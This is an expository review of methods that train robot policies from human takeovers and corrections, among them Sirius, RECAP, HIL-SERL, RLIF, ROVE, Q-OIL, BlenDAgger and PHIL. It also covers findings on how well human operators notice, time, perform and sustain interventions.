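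| Class | Share of recordings | Share in Sirius training | Weight in Sirius | Weight in IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Pre-intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The figure of 15 actions comes from the operator's reaction time. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds on average to respond to a problem, and the robot carries out about 15 actions in that time.

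Sirius therefore assumes that trouble starts no more than two seconds before a takeover. If an operator takes four seconds to react, about 15 bad actions stay in the data with a weight of 0.46, and the policy copies them. An operator who steps in early causes less harm, because Sirius then only throws away some good actions. Sirius also assumes that whatever the operator lets pass is acceptable, so if the operator looks away while the robot scrapes a gear across the board, the scraping counts as normal behaviour.

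Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and on the real gear and coffee-pod tasks. After three rounds of corrections and retraining, they ran the policies without human help. Sirius did 8% better than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% better on the real robot. For the real tasks, they trained each method only once, picked the most promising of five saved versions and ran it 32 times.

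Further simulations support these weights. Success peaked when interventions made up half of the training weight, and it fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any one class. They also tried keeping only 500 runs, out of more than 3,000 for the nut task and more than 1,600 for the tool task. When they discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data and learned twice as fast. None of the four other discard rules matched the results from the full data.

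Only one operator took part in each task's experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. The two-second reaction time may also depend on the operator, so a team with several operators would have to measure it again.

### Labelling every correction as good

Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6, the VLA it presented in November 2025, with a method called RECAP. It combines corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot can also learn from runs in which nobody stepped in. Each round works like this:

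1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator watches some of the runs and corrects mistakes, and people label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Engineers train the value function, which predicts the number of steps left, on all the runs so far. Failed runs get a large penalty.
3. The program uses the value function to calculate whether each of the robot's actions helped, and labels it as good or bad.
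4. Engineers train the VLA on all the actions, with the label as an extra piece of text in its input.

When the robot works, the program always gives the VLA the "good" label, so it produces the kind of action that carried this label in training. Bad actions stay in the data and teach the VLA what to associate with the other label. This is called advantage conditioning, because the label depends on the action's *advantage*:

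A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(state now)

Each step has a reward of −1, so the predicted value, V, is −100 when the robot is 100 steps from finishing. If the value function predicts 85 more steps after the robot has taken ten, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot made 15 steps of progress in ten. If it predicts 95 more steps, the advantage is −10 − 95 + 100 = −5. An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold that engineers set for each task.

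The method can trace a failure back to its cause. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. If the value function has learned that this grip makes insertion difficult, the value drops at the moment of the grasp, and the grasp gets the bad label.

The program skips this test for human corrections and labels them all as good, whatever the value function predicts. Physical Intelligence calls this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But it also says in the same paper that taking over disrupts the task and that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. It recommends using corrections to fix large mistakes and leaving finer points such as speed to the robot's own practice.

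If an operator fumbles while taking over, the fumble also gets the good label. The robot may then repeat it in the same situation, because it is always given that label when it runs. The value function might have scored the fumble as lost time, but the forced label overrides that score.

Training with RECAP on the robot's own experience and corrections more than doubled its successes per hour on the hard tasks of making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

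For box assembly, each of the two rounds had 600 runs without corrections and 360 with them. Output per hour dropped after the first round but was about twice the starting level after the second. The robot had ten minutes for the whole task. It folded the box correctly in about 90% of runs and labelled it in about 90%. Most remaining failures happened because it ran out of time. In a chocolate factory, the robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for real packaging without interruption.

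It is unclear how much the corrections contributed. In a simpler laundry test, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts without corrections, and its output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 runs. In another test without corrections, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. The value function and practice can therefore produce large gains by themselves, at least when the policy already does the task fairly well.

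### Treating a correction as one attempt among many

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, which trains the robot on the teacher's corrections together with the robot's own attempts. It uses the reward to determine which were better, rather than assuming that the teacher's actions are correct.

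Before training, an operator steers the robot to record about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of unfinished states, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart and then provides the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. A second network, the *critic*, learns the value Q(s, a) of each action from the target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

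where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. ThriftyDAgger estimates the chance of success in a similar way. The policy learns to choose actions with high Q. Because γ is below 1, a quick success is worth more than a slow one, so the robot can end up faster than its teacher.

The system stores 20–30 demonstrations in one memory and the robot's own experience in another. Corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its examples from each memory, so corrections appear often, but the policy does not have to copy them.

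Luo and colleagues trained robots on tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a timing belt and assembling a car dashboard. Each final policy succeeded in all 100 test runs, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. The imitation policies used for comparison succeeded in 49.7% of runs on average and took longer, at 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4. On most tasks, these were HG-DAgger policies trained with the same number of runs and about as many interventions.

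Corrections mattered a lot on some tasks. When Luo and colleagues gave the learner 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of runs and never assembled the dashboard. But it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly without any corrections.

HIL-SERL makes a different assumption, about when and how long the teacher helps. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates the value of states and training can become unstable. The overestimation probably occurs because the training data include many successes from states in which the policy alone would fail. A teacher who always completes the task can therefore do more harm than one who briefly corrects the gripper's position and then returns control to the policy.

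The perfect scores may also not carry over to other teams and tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested HIL-SERL, it succeeded in only about 84% of runs, and they write that such systems need a skilled operator.

### Trusting only the moment of takeover

RLIF, an earlier method from the same research group, needs neither good corrections nor a task reward. It gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to everything else. The policy then learns by reinforcement to avoid situations where the teacher steps in. In the braking example, the car gets a penalty for the approach and does not have to copy the emergency stop.

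The method assumes that the teacher is more likely to take over when the robot has chosen a bad action. In simulation, Luo and colleagues gave the teacher two separate parts, a policy that supplies corrections and a value function Q_ref that judges the robot. The teacher takes over with a probability of about 95% if

Q_ref(s, teacher's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ

and about 5% otherwise. The margin δ sets how much worse the robot's action has to be. This lets researchers simulate a teacher who is bad at the task but good at spotting mistakes.

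The table shows scores on two simulated tasks, turning a pen with a robotic hand and walking on two legs. A score of 100 matches the performance of a strong reference policy.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
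| Walking | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

HG-DAgger got much worse as the teacher's skill fell, because it copied the teacher's actions. RLIF kept most of its performance on the pen task and nearly all of it on the walking task. With random takeovers, RLIF scored far lower on the pen task at every skill level and on the walking task with the worst teacher, so its results depended on good judgment about when to take over. On a third task, hopping on one leg, RLIF still scored 75–104 with random takeovers, so timing matters less for some tasks.

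Luo and colleagues also derive upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. Both limits include the same term for copying errors, plus a second term that differs. For DAgger, the second term is the gap between the best policy and the teacher's. For RLIF, it is either that gap or the gap between the best policy and the judge's, whichever is smaller. If the best possible value is 100, the teacher achieves 40 and the judge's policy would achieve 90, this term is 60 for DAgger and 10 for RLIF. The result assumes that the judge would not object to the teacher's own actions, which is hard to guarantee with a clumsy human teacher.

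An experienced person supervised RLIF on two tasks with a real robot arm. In about 20 minutes, the robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

If takeovers no longer correspond to bad actions, RLIF teaches the robot the wrong behaviour. A teacher who reacts two seconds late penalises an action that may have been harmless. Reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to the original mistake, but it also penalises the actions in between. Inattention is worse, because a robot whose teacher has stopped watching receives no penalties, just as if it were doing everything right.

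### Modelling why people step in

Korkmaz and Biyik, in *MILE* (2025), describe the teacher's decision in more detail. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person watching the robot predicts its next action, compares it with what they would do, and steps in if their own action seems considerably better.

MILE uses a probit model, which follows an S-shaped curve, to turn this comparison into a probability that the person will intervene. The more the person's action is worth compared with the robot's expected action, the more likely the person is to intervene. MILE trains the robot's policy together with a model of what the person expects the robot to do.

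The model also learns from runs without a takeover. If the robot passes close to the jar and nobody intervenes, the model treats this as evidence that the person did not expect the robot's action to be much worse than their own. RLIF also learns from such runs, but it does not separately estimate what the person expects.

The model assumes that people decide whether to step in by comparing actions this way. A person who is busy, tired or too confident in the robot may leave it alone for other reasons, and the program could then treat a dangerous movement as acceptable. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to step in once progress has stalled, which a comparison of single actions can miss. Under a model like MILE's, the robot could then attribute a delay to its latest action when the delay began much earlier.

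### Separating recovery from fumbling

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than taking over a single arm. In *ROVE* (2026), the robot pauses while an operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset copies its pose as closely as possible. The operator then controls the robot's body and both hands, but can't feel what the robot's hands touch. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back at first.

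The researchers, from XPENG Robotics and three universities, therefore divide each run with an intervention into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation to the robot's pose, and the recovery. As in RECAP, they penalize each step by 1, but they add a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. The value function then assigns low values to both the robot's mistake and the operator's adaptation, and evaluates the recovery separately.

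Even so, some recoveries are much better than others. An ordinary value function would learn their average, which makes a state look worse than it is for a robot that recovers well. ROVE gives more weight to good outcomes. Its training error is

|τ − 1{V̂ < V}| · (V̂ − V)²

V is the current estimate, and V̂ is the observed reward over the next few steps plus the estimated value after them. The term 1{V̂ < V} is 1 when the outcome is worse than the estimate and 0 otherwise. Outcomes better and worse than the estimate count equally when τ = 0.5, while better ones count nine times as much when τ = 0.9.

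Suppose the operator has recovered from the same state twice, with values of −20 and −100. The average is −60, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is −28, close to the value of the better recovery. The slow recovery, at −100, looks clearly bad compared with that estimate.

ROVE then labels actions good or bad the way RECAP does, with the top 30% by advantage labeled good. It applies the same test to the teacher's actions, so a clumsy correction can be labeled bad.

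The researchers tested ROVE on erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of corrections and retraining, success rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 trials on the whiteboard and from 17 to 26 out of 30 with the toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the interventions, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and often moved hesitantly.

ROVE also had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that labelled everything after the adaptation stage as good. The two systems trained their value functions differently as well, so the comparison does not show how much the labels alone contributed.

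ROVE assumes that engineers can tell when adaptation ends and recovery begins. If they place the boundary too late, they lose some useful data, but if they place it too early, fumbling counts as part of the recovery and the optimistic value function can overvalue it. In one whiteboard test, success fell from 13 to 10 out of 20 trials when the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover. This fits the explanation, but a three-trial difference could easily be chance.

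### Using corrections as hints for exploration

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to work with clumsy corrections. It assumes only that the corrections tend to lead the robot to states worth exploring. A robot that learns by trial and error can spend hours in states unrelated to the task, and even a rough correction can bring it closer to relevant ones.

The method gives a bonus b to every action the teacher takes during an intervention. Adding this bonus to the task reward and training a single critic on the total would raise the estimated value of the robot's mistakes. A critic estimates an action's value from everything that follows it, including a later takeover, so it would credit the mistake just before the takeover with the bonuses for the teacher's corrections.

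Suppose the task reward is 1 on completion, γ is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.5. The robot can choose between two actions:

- **A good action** leads to success ten steps later. Its value is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.
- **A mistake** leads to three corrective steps, which bring the robot back to where it was. Success comes four steps later than it would have, so the task reward alone gives the mistake a value of 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23.

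Now suppose the policy has learned to repeat the corrective steps, so a single critic predicts a bonus for each one. This adds 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) ≈ 1.22 to the value of the mistake, for a total of 1.45. The mistake's estimated value is now about four times that of the good action, so training makes the mistake more likely.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward only:

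Q_task(s, a) → r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

Q_opt(s, a) → r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt. A corrective action gets its own bonus, so the robot is more likely to try that action when in trouble. The mistake gets no bonus, because the teacher wasn't in control at that step and the task critic contains no bonuses. The mistake's value stays at 0.23, below the good action's 0.35.

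Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated 20 × 20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the learner got stuck, but with two critics the learner reached the goal. In simulated robot tasks, success with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while success with a single critic fell as the bonus grew.

The policy also copies corrections to a small extent, which speeds up early learning. As takeovers become rarer, examples with a bonus make up a smaller share of the training data, and the policy learns mainly from the task reward.

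The researchers tried Q-OIL on two tasks with a pair of robot arms. They trained a VLA on 25 demonstrations per task, then froze it and trained a small additional policy to adjust its movements. The comparison method also used reinforcement learning and copied corrections, but had no bonus.

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success without the bonus | Training under human control with Q-OIL | Training under human control without the bonus |
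|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The first task had 30 test runs per method and the second only ten, so the result for the bottle is much stronger.

Q-OIL also beat HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF when four people supervised simulated robots. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks within the limits of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. These short limits favour a method built to learn quickly, and the results do not show which method would be best after longer training.

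If corrections keep leading to dead ends, the bonus leads the robot there too and wastes its practice time. The task reward should eventually outweigh the bonus, provided the teacher steps in less and less. A teacher who keeps taking over out of habit adds new examples that carry the bonus, so the distortion lasts longer.

### When the reward omits the danger

HIL-SERL and Q-OIL can handle clumsy corrections because a task reward defines what counts as good. Relying on this reward becomes a weakness when the teacher steps in for a reason it does not cover.

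Suppose a teacher takes over to slow the arm down near a colleague's hand, although the robot would have completed the task sooner on its own. RECAP labels the slower movement as good, so the policy learns to slow down there. RLIF penalises the robot's last action before the takeover, so the policy learns to avoid the fast approach. Under HIL-SERL, the fast approach leads to the same reward in fewer steps, so the critic gives it a higher value than the slower one. With practice, the policy increasingly favours the movement the teacher tried to prevent. Q-OIL has the same problem once the bonus has faded, though it still has a weak tendency to copy corrections.

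Engineers can add a penalty for such movements to the reward, but only if they anticipate the danger and have a sensor that detects it. They can also limit the robot's movements with controls that are separate from the learned policy. Luo and colleagues used a low-level controller with built-in limits for tasks that involve contact, and Teegavarapu and colleagues kept the arm inside a fixed box. Neither measure would make the arm slow down if a hand reached into the workspace.

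## How well do people intervene?

All these ways of learning from corrections assume at least that the teacher steps in at roughly the right moment. To intervene well, a person must notice trouble, time the takeover, act well while in control, return control at the right moment, and stay alert between interventions. Someone can be able to do one of these without the others. For example, a warehouse worker might see at once that a gripper is about to miss a box but be unable to steer the gripper with a joystick.

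There is little evidence about how well ordinary teachers intervene. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves, usually provide the corrections in intervention experiments.

### Noticing trouble

Teegavarapu and colleagues based Q-OIL on recordings of how people intervene. Eight people who already knew how to steer robots each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched two camera views on a screen and could take control with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

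To judge these interventions, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a *reference policy* and two value functions for each task. V\*(s) estimates the value of following the reference policy from situation s, and Q\*(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in s and then following the policy. Both are higher when fewer steps remain.

Many simulated teachers, including the one used to test RLIF, step in when the robot's latest action is much worse than a better policy's. The eight participants behaved differently. By the reference policy's estimate, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. But takeovers tended to follow a period in which V\* had levelled off or fallen, meaning the robot was no longer making progress.

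Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well different rules predicted interventions in recordings that they had held back:

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Share of predictions that were right | Share of interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule did best, but more than 80% of its predictions were wrong, so stalled progress explains only part of what people do.

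The rule for when a simulated teacher intervenes can change which learning method looks best. Random interventions helped HIL-SERL, while interventions in response to poor actions helped HG-DAgger. Under the progress rule, six methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people. Some earlier comparisons that used simulated teachers might therefore give different results with human teachers.

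People who watch for stalls may miss a mistake that doesn't stop the robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which 27 staff and PhD students supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. In three, the robot got stuck. In the other, it kept moving but chose a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few participants recognised and corrected this.

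A robot arm can be moving smoothly when it is about to hit a glass at the edge of a table. If people mainly react to a lack of progress, they may step in only after the arm has hit the glass.

Even so, people recognise trouble more easily than they foresee it. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) argue that even the most skilled operator may struggle to anticipate every failure that the demonstrations should cover. They taught a robot to scoop rice from one bowl into another. A policy trained on 40 full demonstrations moved an average of 19.8 grams in 45 seconds. When takeovers replaced 20 of the demonstrations, the policy moved 35.4 grams, and the training recordings were 34% shorter. With 60 recordings, the gap was smaller. The policy trained with takeovers moved 49.2 grams and the one trained only on full demonstrations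 moved 41.0, a difference that could be chance with ten trials per policy.

### Timing the takeover

The tunnel study also compared people with different levels of experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on the participants' own accounts of their background. Everyone saw the same recorded runs and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would have done next.

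Novices stepped in earlier than both other groups, relying on obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself, and stepped in closer to the moment when it had been stuck for ten seconds at the planned failure point. The robot then explored more of the tunnels than it did alone. Novices' help made no statistically significant difference to how much it explored, and some of their interventions made things worse.

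These results are less certain than they look. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis treats all 108 missions as independent even though each person completed four. People differ in patience, so four missions by one person provide less information than four missions by different people. The study also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of where people placed their waypoints.

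The advice to wait does not apply to every robot. A tracked vehicle stuck in a tunnel will usually still be there in 20 seconds, so waiting does little harm, but an arm about to push a cup off a table may leave the operator less than a second to act. A navigation study is still relevant to arms because it can show how people judge whether a robot is making progress and how closely their confidence matches their results. But placing a waypoint takes no manual skill, so such a study cannot show how well people steer a gripper.

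Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, citing their own earlier work, that people tend to intervene earlier when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes correct it needlessly. This is a problem for a method like RLIF, which penalises the robot's last action before each takeover, because a needless correction would teach the robot to avoid something it was doing well.

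Late takeovers cause the opposite problem. The two-second reaction time in Sirius was an average over one operator's interventions, and the study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues suggests that other people may choose to wait much longer.

### Acting well

Once in control, the people in the Q-OIL study were often slow or clumsy. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by the delay it caused:

Score(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a\*)

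Here n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal after action a, and a\* is the reference policy's action. If the reference policy would need 20 steps but the person's action raises this to 30, the score is 1.5. The average score was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for human demonstrations. People therefore acted worse when they took over partway through a run than when they did the whole task.

The average may exaggerate the delay, because a small fumble near the goal has a large effect on the ratio. With two steps left, an action that adds four more scores 3. But other measurements also point to poor corrections:

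- The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Picking one of the two actions at random would be right half the time.
- In 83.0% of interventions, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have.
- In 30.1%, the robot was further from the goal at the end of the intervention than at the start.

How well these figures measure human intervention depends on the reference policy. The policy scores a perfect 1.00 by definition, because the researchers compared every action with the policy's choices. Its only criterion is speed, so a person who slows down to be careful near something fragile gets a worse score.

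The reference policy may also do the task differently from the person. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the example of gripping an object from the left or the right. Both can work, but a person who starts moving to the side the policy doesn't use will seem to be wasting time. The researchers think such differences explain why the robots' final policies disagreed with the people who taught them, even though both succeeded about 70–80% of the time.

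In addition, V\* and Q\* are learned estimates. Like the risk scores that robots use to decide when to ask for help, they are probably least reliable in unusual situations, which is often when people step in.

The participants also worked from two pictures on a screen, with no sense of touch. The researchers made the task easier by fixing the starting position and turning off gripper rotation. With a different interface, the same eight people might have made better or worse corrections.

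In the tunnel study, people did not have to steer, but novices and intermediates made poor choices. They often directed the robot onto a detour, and in one tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage that was causing the problem. Experienced participants directed it away from where it had failed.

### When the robot's hand jumps

Some fumbles come from the controls. Li, Huang and colleagues studied takeovers of a two-armed robot whose hands each have 21 joints that can move separately (*Hand-in-the-Loop*, 2026). The operator wears gloves that track finger movements and takes over by pressing a foot pedal. In ordinary teleoperation, the robot's fingers immediately copy the operator's. If the robot is holding a drill while the operator's hand is open, the robot opens its hand and drops it. Li and colleagues call this a "gesture jump".

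Their remedy is to copy only the *change* in the operator's hand since the takeover:

robot's fingers now = robot's fingers at takeover + (operator's fingers now − operator's fingers at takeover)

At the moment of takeover, the part in brackets is zero, so the robot's hand stays as it was. The software then looks for the joint positions closest to this target that don't make the fingers collide. When the operator pinches, it gives extra weight to the distance between thumb and fingertip, because a small error there can make the hand drop a small object.

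Two operators tested the method while the robot held a drill or a bread clip, with 30 takeovers for each object. Compared with direct copying, it reduced the sudden change in the hand's commands by 99.8% for the clip and 99.0% for the drill. The robot kept a stable grip in nearly all trials, whereas direct copying often made it drop the tool or let go of the drill's trigger.

The new controls also helped after the takeover. When the operators picked up and placed small parts, the average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds, and the number of failed grasps in ten trials fell from eight to one. The gap between the two operators' average times shrank from 18.0 seconds to 5.6, so part of the apparent difference in skill came from how well each person coped with the controls. Direct copying was still better for pressing the drill's trigger, with ten successes out of ten compared with eight.

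*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) avoids the mismatch by using a pair of "leader" arms that move along with the robot's own arms while the policy is in control, so the operator can start a correction from the right position. This works well for arms, but a leader device for two hands with 21 joints each would be much harder to build and wear.

### Sharing control during a correction

An operator does not have to take over completely. In BlenDAgger, the robot carries out a mixture of the person's action and the policy's:

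action = (1 − α) · person's action + α · policy's action

The robot's share, α, depends on three things: how closely the two directions agree (S, from −1 to 1), how familiar the situation is to the policy (C, from 0 to 1), and how hard the person pushes the controls (M, from 0 to 1). The target for α is f(S, M) · f(C, M), where

f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

When the person's and the policy's commands point in the same direction and the situation is familiar, S and C are both 1. The robot then keeps 91% of the control at a light push of 0.2, 25% at 0.5, and almost none at full push. If the person pushes in the opposite direction, the robot's share is close to zero however light the push. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and changes it gradually so that the person can adjust.

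Smith and colleagues first acted as teachers themselves. After five rounds of corrections, the robot completed an almond-scooping task in 50% of runs with BlenDAgger and 15% with HG-DAgger. On a task that involved putting a can in a cupboard, the rates were 70% and 40%. Each policy had 20 test runs.

They then tested both methods with 14 people who had little or no experience of controlling a robot arm. With shared control, participants finished successful runs faster and spent fewer steps intervening. The results were inconclusive on whether they found it less work or whether it helped them know when to intervene. Measured changes in the robot's movement at handovers were much smaller, but participants didn't perceive the robot as smoother.

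The participants' corrections produced much smaller improvements than the researchers' had. On the almond task, corrections made with HG-DAgger reduced the robot's success rate to zero in both rounds. BlenDAgger improved the robot in both rounds of both tasks, though it did not beat HG-DAgger in the second round of the cupboard task. Sharing control seems to have protected the robot from some of the participants' errors, since the robot learned from the blended movements rather than from the participants' actions alone.

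Different devices, as well as inexperience, may explain the gap between the two groups of teachers. For the real tasks, the researchers used a virtual-reality controller, while the participants used a 3D mouse, which Smith and colleagues chose because it can be easier to learn. Comparing the two groups on the same device would show how much of the gap comes from skill.

Blended control also has a risk that these experiments did not test. If a person pushes gently to move the arm away from a colleague, a confident policy moving in roughly the same direction keeps most of the control. In an emergency, the person needs a way to override it at once. Hand-in-the-Loop offers a shared mode for small adjustments and a full takeover for serious errors. Robots trained on an hour of data from the shared mode generally did better than those trained on an hour of full takeovers, though Li and colleagues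 tested each policy only ten times per task.

### Seeing the robot's next move

A person who can see what the robot is about to do might step in before it makes a mistake. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system that shows the policy's plan in a headset. Two coloured lines in the real workspace show where the gripper tips will go over the next 1.5 seconds, updated every half second. The operator holds down a trigger to take over.

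The preview is slightly shorter than the two seconds the Sirius operator needed to react. It gives people a head start, but someone who reacts that slowly would still intervene too late to prevent the beginning of a bad movement.

PHIL also changes how the robot learns. While the person is in control, the policy keeps making plans, and the system pairs each rejected plan with what the person did from the same position. Training then makes the person's movement more likely than the rejected plan. With a diffusion policy, PHIL averaged 70.3% success on four real tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without previews. With a VLA, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8% on three of the tasks.

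To find out whether the previews or the training made the difference, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues ran further tests with few initial demonstrations. These are the average success rates over the four tasks, with 25 test runs per task:

| Corrections collected | Robot copies the corrections | Robot also learns from the rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without previews | 37% | 31% |
| With previews | 40% | 54% |
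| Some with and some without | 52% | 12% |

Previews made little difference when the robot only copied the corrections, but they helped a lot when it also learned from rejected plans. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections worked almost as well, but the same mixture made the robot perform very badly when it also learned from rejected plans. Each result comes from five correction runs per task, so the choice of runs may have strongly affected it.

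Previews most clearly improved how the robots moved. Some robots trained on late corrections made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Among robots that learned by copying, the researchers counted 214 of these movements in 120 successful runs after training on late corrections, compared with 21 in 120 runs after training on corrections made with previews. A teacher who always steps in after the error mostly demonstrates how to recover, and the robot can learn to make these movements when they aren't needed.

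### Returning control

The teacher also has to judge when the robot can continue. In the Q-OIL recordings, almost a third of the interventions left the robot further from its goal, which suggests that teachers often misjudge this. Some may have had a good reason, such as backing the robot away from an object to try again from a better angle, but others may have let go too soon.

PHIL helps the operator decide when to return control by showing the policy's new plans throughout the intervention. The operator can wait until the displayed path looks right and then release the trigger. Without a preview, the operator can only find out whether the robot is ready by letting it try.

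AutoIntervene, by Tang and Zhi, automates the decision to switch control between the robot and a person. It compares the camera images and the policy's planned movement with the training data. While the robot works alone, it uses only data from the current stage of the task, so a movement that belongs to a different stage counts as a warning. During an intervention, it searches all the stages, because the person may have completed part of the job. The robot takes over again after the policy produces several acceptable plans in a row.

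In real-world tests on two-armed tasks, the operator spent less time in control with AutoIntervene than when a person decided both when to take over and when to return control, and the retrained robot succeeded more often. This suggests that people may keep control for longer than the robot needs. But a plan that resembles past successes can still be unsafe. If the operator took over because someone had reached into the workspace, the software could return control to the robot while that person's hand was still there.

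### Staying alert

Most studies of corrections involve people who expect the robot to fail soon. In regular use, a good robot may go for hours without needing help. If a robot repeats a two-minute task, a 50% failure rate means one failure every four minutes on average, while a 1% failure rate means one every 200 minutes.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth showed this with radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers call the effect the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, performance mostly declines over the first 15 minutes and then levels off. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists rare events, too little stimulation and hard-to-use displays among the causes. All three could occur when one person watches a reliable robot on a screen.

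A person who has not been following a system closely loses *situation awareness*, the understanding of what the system is doing and what will happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes how complacent or inattentive operators may struggle to understand the system or take back manual control. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* adds that they may have trouble finding the source of a failure and deciding what to do about it. A person teaching a robot might notice that the arm has stopped but not that it is holding the wrong part.

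*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so a less reliable robot would not necessarily keep people more attentive.

This research comes mainly from driving, aviation and laboratory tasks, and the experiments with people teaching robots were not designed to measure the same decline. It probably affects them too. With some learning methods, a lapse would also do lasting damage, because these methods count any behavior the teacher doesn't interrupt as acceptable.

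Many people seem to want the robot to ask for help, which would relieve them of constant watching. In the tunnel study, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask explicitly rather than leave the decision to them. Novices were particularly keen to be asked, while experienced participants were more inclined to step in unprompted, though the effect of experience was not statistically significant. The robot never asked for help in the experiment, so these stated preferences don't measure how well people would respond.

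When a robot requests help, people don't have to watch it constantly, but the person who answers may lack situation awareness because they don't know what led up to the request. The robot would therefore need to show what it was doing and why it stopped.

### The better the robot, the less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem for operators of industrial plants and other automated systems. Their skills fade when they don't use them, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job requires the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

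Robots that learn from corrections fit this pattern closely. Over an eight-hour shift, a robot that fails half of its two-minute tasks gives its teacher about 120 chances to practise intervening. When it fails only 1% of the time, the teacher gets two or three. The remaining failures are also likely to be harder, since the robot will have learned to avoid many of the common ones.

Some methods weight corrections in a way that could make this worse. Sirius and IWR give interventions half of the total training weight, however few there are. If interventions make up only 1% of the recordings, each corrective action has a weight of 50. Each clumsy movement by an out-of-practice teacher could then have more influence on the robot.

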